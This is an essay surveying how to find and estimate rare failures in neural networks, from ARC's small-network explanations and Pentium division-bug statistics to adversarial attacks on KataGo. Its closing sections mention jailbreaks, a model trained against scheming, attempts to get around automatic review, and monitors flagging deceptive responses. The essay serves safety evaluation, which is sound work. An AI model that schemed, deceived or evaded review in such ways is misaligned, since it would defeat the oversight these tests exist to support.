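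Small errors compound most clearly in the matrix that determines how much attention each number gets. A single pattern, about 620 times stronger than the next, accounts for nearly all of this matrix. But the matrix is a product of several others, and when Gross and colleagues simplified each of those separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the possible error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless.

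### Inputs that an average guarantee leaves open

A guaranteed accuracy of 95.31% leaves about 787,000 sequences uncertified, although the networks get only about 13,000 wrong on average. A guaranteed average accuracy of b rules out complete failure on a class of inputs only if the class has a probability greater than 1 − b. To rule out complete failure on ten-digit sums whose carry crosses all ten columns, the guarantee would have to exceed 99.99999995%.

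However, the proof also shows which sequences it certifies, so an evaluator could run the network on only the rest. For the second proof in the table, this would take about a twentieth of the work of testing every sequence, and together with the proof it would show whether the network is right on every input. This wouldn't work for 20-digit addition, because a twentieth of all possible sums is still far too many to test.

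The explanation can also guide the search for wrong inputs. The copying step is reliable only for numbers of about 7 and above, because for smaller numbers the weights may favour a different output. This hardly matters when the sequence contains a larger number, which takes most of the attention. When all four numbers are below 7, the explanation gives no reason to expect a right answer. There are 7^4 = 2,401 such sequences, or 0.014% of the total (Gross and colleagues put it at 0.012%). A random test of 10,000 sequences would include one or two of them.

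The network may also be wrong on near ties. In the sequence 39, 39, 40, 39, the 40 gets 3.4 / (3.4 + 3), or about 53%, of the attention, so the network has much less margin than usual. Only 252 sequences have three numbers exactly one below the largest.

Neither class necessarily contains errors, but checking both takes only about 2,600 runs. For rare inputs, using a partial explanation this way looks more practical than the guarantee, because the evaluator only needs to understand the network well enough to identify which inputs the explanation doesn't cover.

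### Proofs for larger networks

Later work has tightened the guarantees without making the proofs practical for large models. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a follow-up on networks trained on group operations, a family of algebra problems, where a more detailed explanation gave a better guarantee at the same proof length. But people still had to write a new proof by hand for each network and task.

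*Interactions between crosscoder features* proposes a way to automate this. A *crosscoder* is a second network that rewrites the internal values of many layers as combinations of shared features, with only a few features active at a time. In principle, a single general method could turn any crosscoder into a proof about the network it describes.

The recipe shows why errors can grow with depth. If a layer can stretch the difference between two internal states by a factor of up to K, the error bound after that layer is K times the previous bound, plus any new error the layer adds. With K = 2 in every layer, an error from the first layer may be 512 times as large by the tenth.

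The proof treats each feature separately, which adds error when several features act on the same neuron. In a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the strongest feature at a neuron supplied only 30% of the total feature input on average. Penalizing interactions during the crosscoder's training raised this to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy, and to 80% when the reconstruction loss was allowed to rise by a fifth. Even so, the method gives a meaningful bound only within a single feed-forward layer, and the bound for the whole model is too loose to be informative.

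Interactions matter especially for rare inputs, because a rare class can be a combination of common features. In decimal addition, columns that sum to 9 are common, but six in a row are rare. An explanation that treats each column separately could be accurate on every column and still miss a carry that passes through all six.

### Networks small enough to explain

ARC released AlgZoo in January 2026 to find out how far researchers can currently get in fully explaining a network. It contains networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The family of networks ARC has studied longest is trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence.

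ARC requires an explanation to produce a *mechanistic estimate*, a figure for the network's accuracy deduced from its structure instead of from test results. Such an estimate can be crude, such as assuming before any analysis that a network choosing among ten positions is right 10% of the time. ARC therefore compares the estimate's squared error with that of random sampling with the same amount of computation. For a network that is right 95.3% of the time, 1,000 random tests typically give an error of about 0.7 percentage points, so a mechanistic estimate using as much computation should have a smaller error than that. Since one estimate could be close by luck, ARC averages the squared error over many altered networks, made by adding noise to the parameters.

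"Fully understood" is a stricter standard. ARC measures the surprises in an explanation in bits. A check that was equally likely to pass or fail counts as one bit, and finding two values equal to within one part in 2,048 counts as 11 bits, because 2^11 = 2,048. ARC then adds any surprise about the network's accuracy that remains after the explanation. The network is fully understood if the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimization used to select its parameters. This excludes explanations that just list every case.

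The smallest network ARC describes in detail has ten parameters and takes two numbers as input, so the second-largest is the smaller one. Near a tie, the network gives the two numbers weights that differ by about one part in 2,048, so it picks the wrong one when they differ by less than about 0.05% in the wrong direction. These inputs form two slivers of the plane of possible pairs that together make up 1/(2π × 2,048) of it, or about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured error rate. The surprises add up to about 40 bits, which ARC thinks plausibly matches the optimization.

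This account of the mechanism identifies a systematic error, gives its frequency on random inputs, and lets anyone construct examples. It also shows that someone who used the network to compare repeated measurements that always agree to within 0.05% could get about half the answers wrong. ARC could repair the network by setting its ten parameters to 1 or −1 in the right pattern, which makes it exact.

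The next network has 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC roughly matched the efficiency of sampling by exploiting approximate symmetries. ARC believes it more or less fully understands this network, the largest for which it claims this.

The 432-parameter network reads ten numbers, has 16 hidden neurons and is right 95.3% of the time. Parts of it are easy to follow. One neuron subtracts the largest number so far from the incoming number and keeps any excess, and another adds that excess to the running maximum one step later. After the inputs 3, 1 and 5, the two neurons hold 2 and 3, which sum to the maximum, 5. Three more neurons use these to track the largest number with one position left out, which gives the second-largest number when the position left out holds the largest.

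Most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections that ARC couldn't untangle. ARC used the same idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time, but the handmade network needs 22 hidden neurons, and most of the trained network's neurons have no known counterpart in it. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to estimate the trained network's accuracy as efficiently as random sampling does.

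Others have since taken up the challenge. Keane sorted the neurons into groups such as "comparators" and "wave neurons", and found that the network gets every answer right if all the inputs except the two largest are set to zero. Its errors therefore come from interference by the smaller numbers, and an evaluator could look for them among sequences in which the third-largest number is close to the second. A mechanistic estimate would also require deducing from the weights how often this interference changes the answer, which Keane's description doesn't do.

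### Estimates for untrained networks

ARC has had more success with untrained networks. Its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a method for multilayer perceptrons with random parameters. The method tracks statistics such as the means and correlations of the internal values from layer to layer, without running the network on any inputs. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it beat sampling over a wide range of computing budgets, in some cases with less than a hundredth of the computation.

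The method works because the internal values of such networks are close to normally distributed. Training creates structure that breaks this approximation, and ARC has not yet extended the method to trained networks.

Depth is a problem for mechanistic methods even in untrained networks. In 2026 ARC launched a public contest to improve on its method, and said it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely. The first full round used networks with 32 hidden layers. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), written by a contestant with help from a language model, summarizes the published entries. One new mechanistic method had 77% less squared error than a version of ARC's own, but still about eight times as much as a sampling method that spreads its inputs evenly. This is evidence against the idea that mechanistic methods already have the advantage,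 but it doesn't refute ARC's prediction, which concerned the best possible algorithms. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) describes another round, open until 17 October 2026, with networks four times as wide and half as deep, which should suit mechanistic methods better.

### What an explanation can miss

Researchers usually develop an explanation by watching a network process ordinary inputs, so the explanation can miss the same rare failures that a random test misses. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) calls detecting failures on unfamiliar inputs a significant challenge for current interpretability. A tidy pattern also doesn't guarantee that a network is correct. The flip-flop transformers with sharpened attention looked easier to explain than the others but still made errors.

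An entrant in ARC's contest tried to save computation by removing units that rarely became active in about 1,000 trial runs on ordinary inputs. According to jamesrahenry, removal was harmless at cutoffs of up to eight activations, but a cutoff of 16 doubled the squared error and one of 64 increased it more than fiftyfold. A unit that responds only to a one-in-a-million class of inputs would probably never become active in those trials, so it would look unnecessary.

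The best approach is to derive the explanation of a network from its connections instead of from its observed activity. If no part of a network that does addition carries information from the units column to the thousands digit, that is true for every input, including sums nobody has tried. A proof also covers every input, but it may guarantee very little.

Another difficulty is that training seldom finds the solution a person would design, and the 432-parameter network is the clearest case. One response is to train for simplicity. The network that Lan and colleagues evolved was so compact that they could prove it adds all integers. Someone who can build a better network by hand, as ARC did, may not need to explain the trained one, but this works only for tasks that people already know how to solve. ARC doesn't need people to follow its explanations, so it would accept an explanation that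 is as long as the network itself.

The amount of computation required may be the hardest obstacle. ARC explained the ten-parameter network by checking six regions of the input plane one by one, and the number of such regions can grow exponentially with depth. ARC hopes to keep the computation needed to find an explanation proportional to that used in training by building up the explanation as training proceeds. Doubling the computation used in training would be well worthwhile for a reliable way to find rare catastrophic errors. But for trained networks, ARC has so far reported only partial progress toward this proportionality, for a two-layer network in which only the second layer is trained.

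Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some deliberately planted errors are impossible to find by any efficient inspection, though this doesn't settle whether accidental errors can be found. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) suggests that an estimator will probably need a record of how the network's parameters came about, whether the network was trained or maliciously chosen. An evaluator who receives only the finished network would not have this record.

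## Estimating failure rates too small to sample

An evaluator who can't explain a network well enough to deduce its error rate can still try to measure it. A reliability engineer would accept a measured rate if it is low compared with the harm a failure would do. But failures may be so rare that no test of practical size contains one.

### Tests without a failure

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of the inputs it will meet in use, and a tester draws n inputs independently from the same distribution. The system passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)^n. For small p this is close to e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3 (the natural logarithm of 20). If all n tests pass, the tester can therefore put the failure rate below 3/n with 95% confidence, meaning that a system with a higher rate would fail at least once in 95% or more of such sets of n tests.

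After a thousand passes, the limit on the failure rate is 0.3%. After a million, it is 3 in a million. (The figure for Quirke and colleagues' adders is higher, at 3.7 per million, because it comes from a two-sided interval, which allows only 2.5% on the upper side.) A model that answers a billion queries a day could still fail 3 million times a day after passing a thousand tests, or 3,000 times a day after passing a million.

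The limit can be far above the true rate. The six-column rule fails on about six in a million random 20-digit sums, so it would pass a thousand tests 99.4% of the time, and the tester's limit would then be almost 500 times the true rate. A million tests would reveal at least one failure 99.8% of the time.

Ruling out failures in use takes many more tests than there will be uses. To keep the chance of any failure in N uses below 1%, the failure rate p has to be below about 0.01/N, and confirming such a low rate takes about 300N tests without a failure.

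### Life-critical failure rates

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) applied this reasoning to requirements such as a failure probability of 10^-9 for a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this requirement fails about once in 10^10 hours, so a tester running one copy would wait more than a million years on average to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

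Faster tests help only if inputs arrive slowly in use. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to about 16 months. But a flight-control computer receives ten or more inputs a second, which is at least 360,000 in ten hours, so the failure rate per input has to be below 3 × 10^-15.

The argument is weaker for a network that only adds numbers. If the network can do 10,000 sums a second and a calculator supplies the correct answers, three billion tests take about three and a half days. If the network makes no errors in those tests, we can estimate that its error rate is below one in a billion sums.

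Extrapolating from the fall in a program's failure rate as engineers repair faults can still require impractically long testing. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the share of inputs that caused a failure fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the flight requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years at ten tests a second.

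Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in tests of a command-and-control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testers find the faults that cause frequent failures first, and those that rarely cause failures remain. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error about once in 5,000 years of running. A thousand such faults would together cause an error about every five years, and repairing any one of them would hardly change that rate.

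In Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 analysis, a system that has run for t₀ hours without a failure has a t₀/(t₀ + t) chance of running for t more without one. The chance that it will run for as long again is therefore even, and after 1,000 hours the chance of another 10,000 is one in eleven. Anyone who wants to claim more needs other evidence, such as the developer's record. But if ten earlier products all met their targets and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will is only 11/12. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that to claim a median of a million hours before failure after a thousand-hour test, an observer essentially has to believe the claim before the test begins.

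### The Pentium division error

All these calculations assume that the test inputs have the same distribution as the inputs in actual use. An error in Intel's Pentium processor, released in 1993, shows how much the estimates depend on this assumption. The faulty algorithm was designed by hand, and the cause of its error is known exactly.

The Pentium divides numbers using a form of long division in base 4. At each step, it uses the first few bits of the divisor and of the remainder to look up the next digit of the answer in a table with 2,048 entries. The digits run from −2 to 2, so a negative digit can correct an earlier one that was slightly too high. Five entries held 0 instead of 2, an error too large for later digits to correct.

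Intel blamed a script that had left the five entries out of the table. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) reconstructs the table from the transistors on the chip and counts 16 missing entries, 11 of which have no effect. It attributes all 16 omissions to a mathematical mistake.

The error was systematic, so a faulty Pentium always gave 1.33374 instead of 1.33382 for 4,195,835 / 3,145,727. On random numbers, it occurred in about one in 9 billion divisions. *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug* (Edelman, 1997) proves that the error can occur only if the divisor has six 1s in a row at a particular place in its binary form. Even then, the calculation can reach a bad entry in the table only from the entry directly below it.

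Random testing of a finished chip could still have found the error. *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug* (Pratt, 2005) equates 9 billion divisions with 75 minutes of division time, so less than four hours of random division would have given a 95% chance of hitting the error, if the tester had correct answers for comparison. Tests written to cover each part of the design might have done worse because, as Pratt points out, engineers will not write a test for a table entry they believe is unreachable.

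Intel's engineers found the error in mid-1994. Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, found it independently that autumn while adding up the reciprocals of twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by 2). In *Pentium FDIV flaw* (Nicely, 2011), he describes running the calculation on several computers and computing each reciprocal by two methods as a check. In June, a count of primes disagreed with the published value. He spent months looking for mistakes in his own program and found a faulty compiler during the search.

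In October, his Pentium and an older 486 gave different values for the sum of the reciprocals. He traced the difference to one pair of primes, 824,633,702,441 and 824,633,702,443, and reproduced it on other Pentiums. Comparing two different machines revealed the error even though he had no list of correct reciprocals.

### Different inputs and different rates

Intel and IBM then disagreed about how often ordinary users would get wrong answers. Intel assumed that every bit pattern was equally likely and that a typical spreadsheet user did 1,000 divisions a day. Under those assumptions, the user would get a wrong answer about once every 25,000 years (Intel's published figure was 27,000).

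IBM (1994) replied that the numbers in spreadsheets are not random bit patterns. Binary arithmetic can't represent 4.1 or 1.1 exactly, so 4.1 − 1.1 gives a number slightly different from 3, with a long run of 1s in its binary form. Adding, subtracting or dividing simple decimal amounts often produces such divisors. IBM assumed that one divisor in 1,000 was at risk and that one numerator in 100,000 would then cause an error, which gives one wrong answer in 100 million divisions. It estimated that a user does 4.2 million divisions a day and would therefore get a wrong answer every 24 days.

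The two estimates differ by a factor of almost 400,000. The different input distributions account for a factor of 90, and the different numbers of divisions account for the remaining factor of 4,200. Both companies were describing the same chip, and their estimates could differ this much without either company making a measurement error.

Pratt tried two more distributions. In one, a program started with the number 1 and repeatedly added, subtracted, multiplied and divided its own results. In the other, he divided whole numbers up to 100 that he had "bruised" by subtracting a millionth from each.

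| Numbers divided | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Random bit patterns (Intel) | 1 in 9 billion |
| Results of simple decimal arithmetic (IBM) | 1 in 100 million |
| Results of random arithmetic starting from 1 (Pratt) | 1 in 4 million |
| Bruised whole numbers (Pratt, counting only relative errors of a millionth or more) | 1 in 400 |

The highest of these rates is more than 20 million times the lowest. The table strongly supports Littlewood and Strigini's view that reliability is a property of a product in a particular environment. It doesn't settle whether Intel or IBM was right about spreadsheets. IBM competed with Intel, and Nicely thought IBM's estimate was greatly exaggerated. He pointed out that about a million people had used Pentiums for over a year without anyone noticing an error.

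But if IBM was right, those million people together were getting about 40,000 wrong answers a day, most of them off only in the fifth digit or later. Few people check a spreadsheet that closely. The lack of complaints is therefore better evidence that the errors did little harm than that they were rare. Edelman thought it might not be feasible to evaluate the risk to users. Intel eventually replaced the chips for everyone, at a cost of $475 million.

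### Estimating below the reach of sampling

Some methods can estimate rates well below 3/n if the input distribution is known. Wu and Hilton estimate how often a random input from a fixed distribution produces an output with a given yes-or-no property. They used language models with one, two and four layers. The inputs were random strings of tokens, such as English words or pieces of Python code, and the property was that the model chose one particular next token.

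Wu and Hilton tested the estimators on tokens with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5. They found the true probabilities by running the model on more than four billion inputs, but let each estimator run it only 65,536 times.

*Importance sampling* draws inputs from a distribution in which failures are more common. To correct for the change, it weights each failure by its probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the new one.

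For example, the six-column rule gets a given digit wrong in about 5 of every 10 million random sums. A tester could generate sums in which the digits in each of the six columns to the right of that digit add up to 9 half the time instead of a tenth of the time. The error also needs a carry into those columns, so it would occur in one sum in 128, and 10,000 tests would contain about 78 errors. The tester weights each error by (0.1/0.5)^6, or 0.000064, to correct for the oversampling. Multiplying 78 by 0.000064 and dividing by 10,000 gives the original rate of 5 in 10 million. If the tester drew 10,000 sums at random instead, they would almost certainly contain no errors.

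This tester already knew that 9s matter, but Wu and Hilton's estimators have to search for the dangerous inputs. They use gradients to identify which input tokens raise the score of the target token, and draw those more often. One version adjusts the sampling at each position separately. Another takes a random walk through the inputs, changing one token at a time, so it can also find tokens that matter only in combination. If the search finds no input that produces the target, the estimate is zero.

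*Activation extrapolation* runs the model on ordinary inputs, which avoids the search. It records the internal values just before the output and fits a probability distribution to them. The estimate is the share of that distribution that would produce the target. Wu and Hilton's main version splits each recorded set of values into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part. In principle, 65,536 runs give more than four billion combinations, enough to include events with a probability of one in a billion.

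Both kinds of estimator beat direct sampling, and importance sampling was generally the more accurate of the two. Wu and Hilton remain interested in activation extrapolation because it can give a useful answer when no search finds an example. Its weak point is that it assumes the two parts are independent, when uncorrelated values can still depend on each other. The method also can't represent a failure that requires internal values unlike any combination of ordinary ones.

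In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu studied the same problem in July 2026. They found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, and that recombining the two parts tended to overestimate. They also objected to how Wu and Hilton had scored the estimators. The score was undefined for an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton had adjusted the estimates using the true probabilities, which an evaluator wouldn't have in practice.

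Parulekar and Liu's own estimator breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If one in ten of the samples that reach each of nine thresholds passes it, one in a billion passes all nine. The estimator starts with many sets of internal values and keeps those that score above the first threshold. It copies these, varies the copies slightly, and repeats the process at each higher threshold. It then multiplies together the shares that passed each threshold. The varied copies follow a fitted distribution, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on how good the fit is.

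When over- and underestimates counted about equally, this estimator beat the best earlier estimator that works on internal values in the one-layer and four-layer models, and nearly tied with it in the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, the older estimator's tendency to overestimate became an advantage. A tester worried about a catastrophe may reasonably prefer the less accurate method. Both studies used small models and artificial inputs, so neither shows how well these estimators would work on a large model in ordinary use.

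### Rare inputs and rare answers

Wu and Hilton's models always give the same output for the same input. Deployed language models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can produce a good answer on one try and a bad one on the next. A failure rate of one in 100,000 could mean that every prompt fails once in 100,000 tries, or that one prompt in 100,000 fails every time. Taking the majority answer from several tries would almost eliminate the failures in the first case but would not help in the second.

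Jones and colleagues measure the probability that a prompt produces a specified bad output, then forecast the highest such probability among many more prompts. They fit a curve to the ten riskiest prompts in a small test set. On this curve, the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks toward zero by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. For example, if the highest probability were 10^-8 among 100 prompts and 10^-4 among 1,000, the forecast would be 10^-2 for 10,000 prompts and 10^-1 for 100,000.

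They tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted all the prompts instead of only the riskiest ones.

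*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) examines a related question, how likely at least one of n prompts is to exceed a chosen level of risk. If a share F of prompts is below that level, the probability is 1 − F^n. With F at 99.99% and 10,000 prompts, the probability is 63%.

Both methods assume that the prompts in the test set and those in use come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues' forecast also requires the riskiest test prompts to belong to the same family as the riskiest prompts in use. If the worst prompts in use work by a different mechanism, a curve fitted to the test prompts gives no information about them.

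### Amplifying a failure

Reichherzer and colleagues estimate how often a model fails on a given prompt. In their main example, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model, to write functions that always take the same time to compare two secret codes. The model fails if it writes an ordinary equality test, whose running time can reveal part of the secret. Their method, called ALE for "amplify, locate, estimate", makes the failure more common and then uses the result to estimate the original rate.

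At each token, the amplification compares the probabilities given by the original and fine-tuned models, then reverses the change made by fine-tuning and continues past the original model's probabilities. If fine-tuning made the odds of an unsafe token ten times lower, each further step in reverse makes them ten times higher.

Reichherzer and colleagues first scan different amounts of amplification without checking answers for failures. They use how far the outputs drift from the original model's to pick a point where the logarithm of the failure rate should still rise linearly with amplification. In the main example, they picked a point 4.5 steps beyond the original model, or 5.5 beyond the fine-tuned one, then checked 1,024 answers there and found 124 failures, about 12%.

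They calculate the slope of the line from the same 124 failures, using how quickly the probability of each failing answer changes with the amplification. If each step back made failures five times rarer, 5.5 steps would lower the rate from 12% to about 1.7 in 100,000. Errors in the slope grow over this distance. In this example, a 10% error in the slope would change the final estimate by a factor of about 2.4.

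In 37 of 41 test cases, the estimate was within a factor of three of the rate found by direct counting, down to rates of about one in 100,000. Direct counting at such rates can require hundreds of thousands of answers. The agreement is good evidence for the method on short pieces of code, although some of the direct counts included as few as five failures and are therefore uncertain.

The two least accurate estimates were about eight times too low and five times too high. Estimates tend to be too high when the amplified model fails so often that its failure rate can't rise much further, because the line bends there. The method therefore gives no estimate if more than half of the amplified answers fail.

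Reichherzer and colleagues also applied importance sampling to the same amplified answers. This worked well when amplification produced the same kinds of failing programs as the fine-tuned model. In one coding task, the amplified answers included none of the failing programs found by direct counting, and importance sampling estimated a failure rate about 75 times too low. The straight-line estimate for that task was 31% too high.

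ALE requires the token probabilities of both models. It also requires that the fine-tune changed how often the failure occurs, because otherwise reversing the fine-tune won't amplify the failure.

### Failures that nobody has specified

All of these estimators require someone to specify the failure in advance, whether as a particular token, instructions for a named substance, or code that a checking program rejects. The estimate does not include any other kind of failure in the same outputs.

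This is less of a limit for exact tasks, because "the answer is not the correct sum" covers every wrong sum, including those in classes nobody has thought of. An evaluator without the correct answers can instead estimate how often a network violates a consistency relation.

Specifying a failure doesn't ensure that an estimator can detect it. The six-column rule gives gradient-guided importance sampling no more help than it gives a step-by-step search. Jones and colleagues' forecasts need some test prompts to be riskier than others. If a network followed the rule exactly and was equally confident about every sum, the riskiest of 1,000 random sums would look just like the rest, and an estimate of zero would mean only that the method had found no differences in risk to use.

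The simple limit of 3/n doesn't have this weakness. It covers unknown classes of inputs as well as known ones, as long as the tester can recognize a wrong answer and samples from the distribution of use. If the network passes all of a million tests, a class of inputs on which it always fails can't make up more than about 3 in a million of that distribution, at 95% confidence, though rarer classes can still go undetected.

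A tester can look for rare failures by repeating the random test on other distributions, each with its own limit. Finding the Pentium's error with 95% probability takes about 27 billion divisions of random bit patterns, but only about 1,200 divisions of Pratt's "bruised" whole numbers, which fall just short of a whole number. Such numbers are common in computer arithmetic, so a tester could have thought of trying them without knowing that the table had missing entries.

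## What can be claimed for safety-critical systems

The Pentium's failure rate depended heavily on which numbers people divided. So when one failure could kill someone or empty a bank account, the people in charge need to know how a kind of input that was rare in testing could become common later.

### How a rare class becomes common

Suppose a network that adds numbers gives a wrong answer whenever the digits in seven particular columns each add up to 9. With random digits, this happens on average once in ten million additions, so a million random tests would have about a 90% chance of missing the error.

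A change of users alone may make the rare input common. If a firm adds fees full of 0s to prices full of 9s, half of its columns might sum to 9. All seven columns would then sum to 9 in about one of every 128 additions, assuming the columns are independent, which is 78,000 times as often as in the test.

An opponent who tries 1,000 random sums a second, and checks the answers with a calculator, will find a failing sum in under three hours on average. They can then submit that sum as often as they like, which can raise the failure rate to anything up to 100%.

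A system that chooses among many options can also select the rare inputs on which it is wrong. Suppose it generates many plans and carries out the one a network scores highest, but the network overrates one plan in ten million so much that it outscores every correctly rated plan. If the system generates a million plans, there is a 9.5% chance that at least one is overrated, and it will then carry out an overrated plan. With ten million plans, the chance is 63%, so generating more plans makes the system more likely to act on the error.

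Even if the distribution of inputs doesn't change, a service that answers a billion queries a day will fail about 100 times a day if it fails on one query in ten million.

More random testing helps only with this last problem of volume. By the 3/n rule, 30 million tests without a failure put the failure rate below one in ten million, but that limit no longer holds once the mix of inputs changes. Wu and Hilton worry most about deliberate changes, such as *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that people write to get around a language model's safety training.

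### A Go program that misjudges rings

The board game Go is an unusually clear example of the errors an opponent can find. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, and a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, learned by playing against itself. It combines a neural network with a search through possible moves, measured in *visits*. With 4,096 visits per move, it is much stronger than the best human players.

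In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its parameters. The adversary learned only from its own moves, and when it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as it began to win.

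The first adversary won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search, by getting KataGo to pass too early and lose on points. Training the adversary took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early and trained an adversary again, and it found a weakness that search didn't remove.

An adversary trained against the Go program KataGo gets it to enclose a small group of stones in a ring of its own stones, then surrounds the ring. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes how KataGo misses many chances to save the ring and keeps predicting a win with high confidence long after it has lost. The adversary won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 search visits per move and 72% when it used ten million. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

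The adversary beats KataGo but loses to amateurs. Human experts have copied its method and beaten several superhuman programs without help from a computer. KataGo's record against ordinary opponents did not reveal this weakness.

### How well the defences worked

KataGo's developers began training it on ring positions in December 2022. They started 0.08% of its practice games from such positions, and later a few tenths of a percent. The new versions defended well against the original adversary. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested whether these versions could also withstand new adversaries, and tried two further defences of its own.

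Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. Separately, they tried a different type of network. KataGo used a convolutional network, in which each point on the board exchanges information only with its neighbours. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network learns a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that the rule fails on large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a transformer, which can connect distant points directly.

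The table gives the win rates of adversaries trained against each version, including those from the earlier work.

| Program | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no defence against rings | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo 2022, no defence against rings | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo December 2023, with more of this training | 4,096 | 65% |
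| KataGo May 2024, with newer attacks added | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

All these adversaries used rings that differed in size and in the shape of the stones inside them, differences that hardly matter to a human defender. Another adversary exploited an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating a position. This adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits.

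The transformer result is good evidence that convolution isn't the cause, since the same weakness appeared without it. Tseng and colleagues suspect training by self-play, in which a program plays only against opponents that share its blind spots. *ResTNet* (2024) reports that mixing convolutional and transformer layers significantly reduced an attack's average success rate, which had been 70.44%. A better design may therefore reduce the weakness without removing it.

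These results suggest that training on a known kind of rare error does not always remove it. Everyone involved knew which class of inputs caused the errors and had plenty of examples, and in the nine-round defence, KataGo played 18% of its training games against an adversary. It learned to win more than 95% of its games against the adversaries it had met, but it didn't learn a general rule about rings. Long carries are much easier to teach because the same small step works in every column, whereas a fight around a ring depends on the whole position.

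The defences did make attacks harder. One new adversary won 81% of games against the nine-round version at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. The obstacle is the computation needed to find the attacks, which was 18 times as much as was needed to train KataGo to resist them.

KataGo has since gained new transformer networks. AI Sensei, a service that analyses Go games, reports that they give much stronger analysis, with fewer misreadings of complicated fights. This doesn't show that they handle rings, because the transformer of Tseng and colleagues also played at a professional level. Nobody seems to have published a new attack trained against these networks, so it is unclear whether the weakness remains.

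In July 2026, the top-ranked human player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo two games to one, as 강 reported in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (2026). He had a two-stone head start and extra time, according to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026). The match compared ordinary playing strength, so it provides little evidence about rings.

### Reading a reported rate of zero

Developers often publish a *system card*, a document that includes safety test results, with a new AI model. Reichherzer and colleagues cite the card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which reports a 0.0% rate of attempts to get around an automatic review and states that the model made none. They don't give the number of samples, which is needed to set an upper limit on the true rate. At 95% confidence, that limit would be 1% with 300 independent samples and 0.01% with 30,000.

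Because of rounding, a rate printed as 0.0% could also mean four failures in 10,000, so the statement that there were no attempts is useful.

Reichherzer and colleagues do give the number of samples for another result of zero. Schoen and colleagues tested a version of OpenAI's o4-mini that had been trained against *scheming*, the covert pursuit of aims its developers don't share. In one test the researchers found no misgrading in 2,800 runs, which puts the upper limit on its rate at 3/2,800, or about 0.11%.

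The limit applies to that version of the model on that test's distribution of prompts. It also depends on how many different situations the runs cover. Suppose the 2,800 runs were 100 runs in each of 28 situations. The average failure rate over those 28 would still be below 0.11%. But if the situations were a random sample from a larger set, the model could fail every time in up to about 10% of that set, because the evaluators would have tried only 28 independent situations.

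The limit also assumes that the evaluators notice every failure. If their grader catches only half of all failures, the limit doubles to 0.21%. The limit doesn't hold at all if developers kept adjusting the model until it had no failures on this same test, because the test is no longer a fresh sample.

A result above zero can be more informative than a zero, because it could serve as a baseline for measuring an improvement. OpenAI ran its o1 model on 100,000 synthetic prompts, and an automatic monitor flagged 0.17% of the responses as deceptive. Those roughly 170 flags put the rate of flags on such prompts between about 0.15% and 0.20%. The two tests measured different behaviour, so they can't show which model is safer.

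### From wrong sums to harmful conduct

We may not learn much from errors in addition about the safety of an AI system that gives advice or acts for its users, because addition has an exact answer and a known structure, while harmful conduct often has neither.

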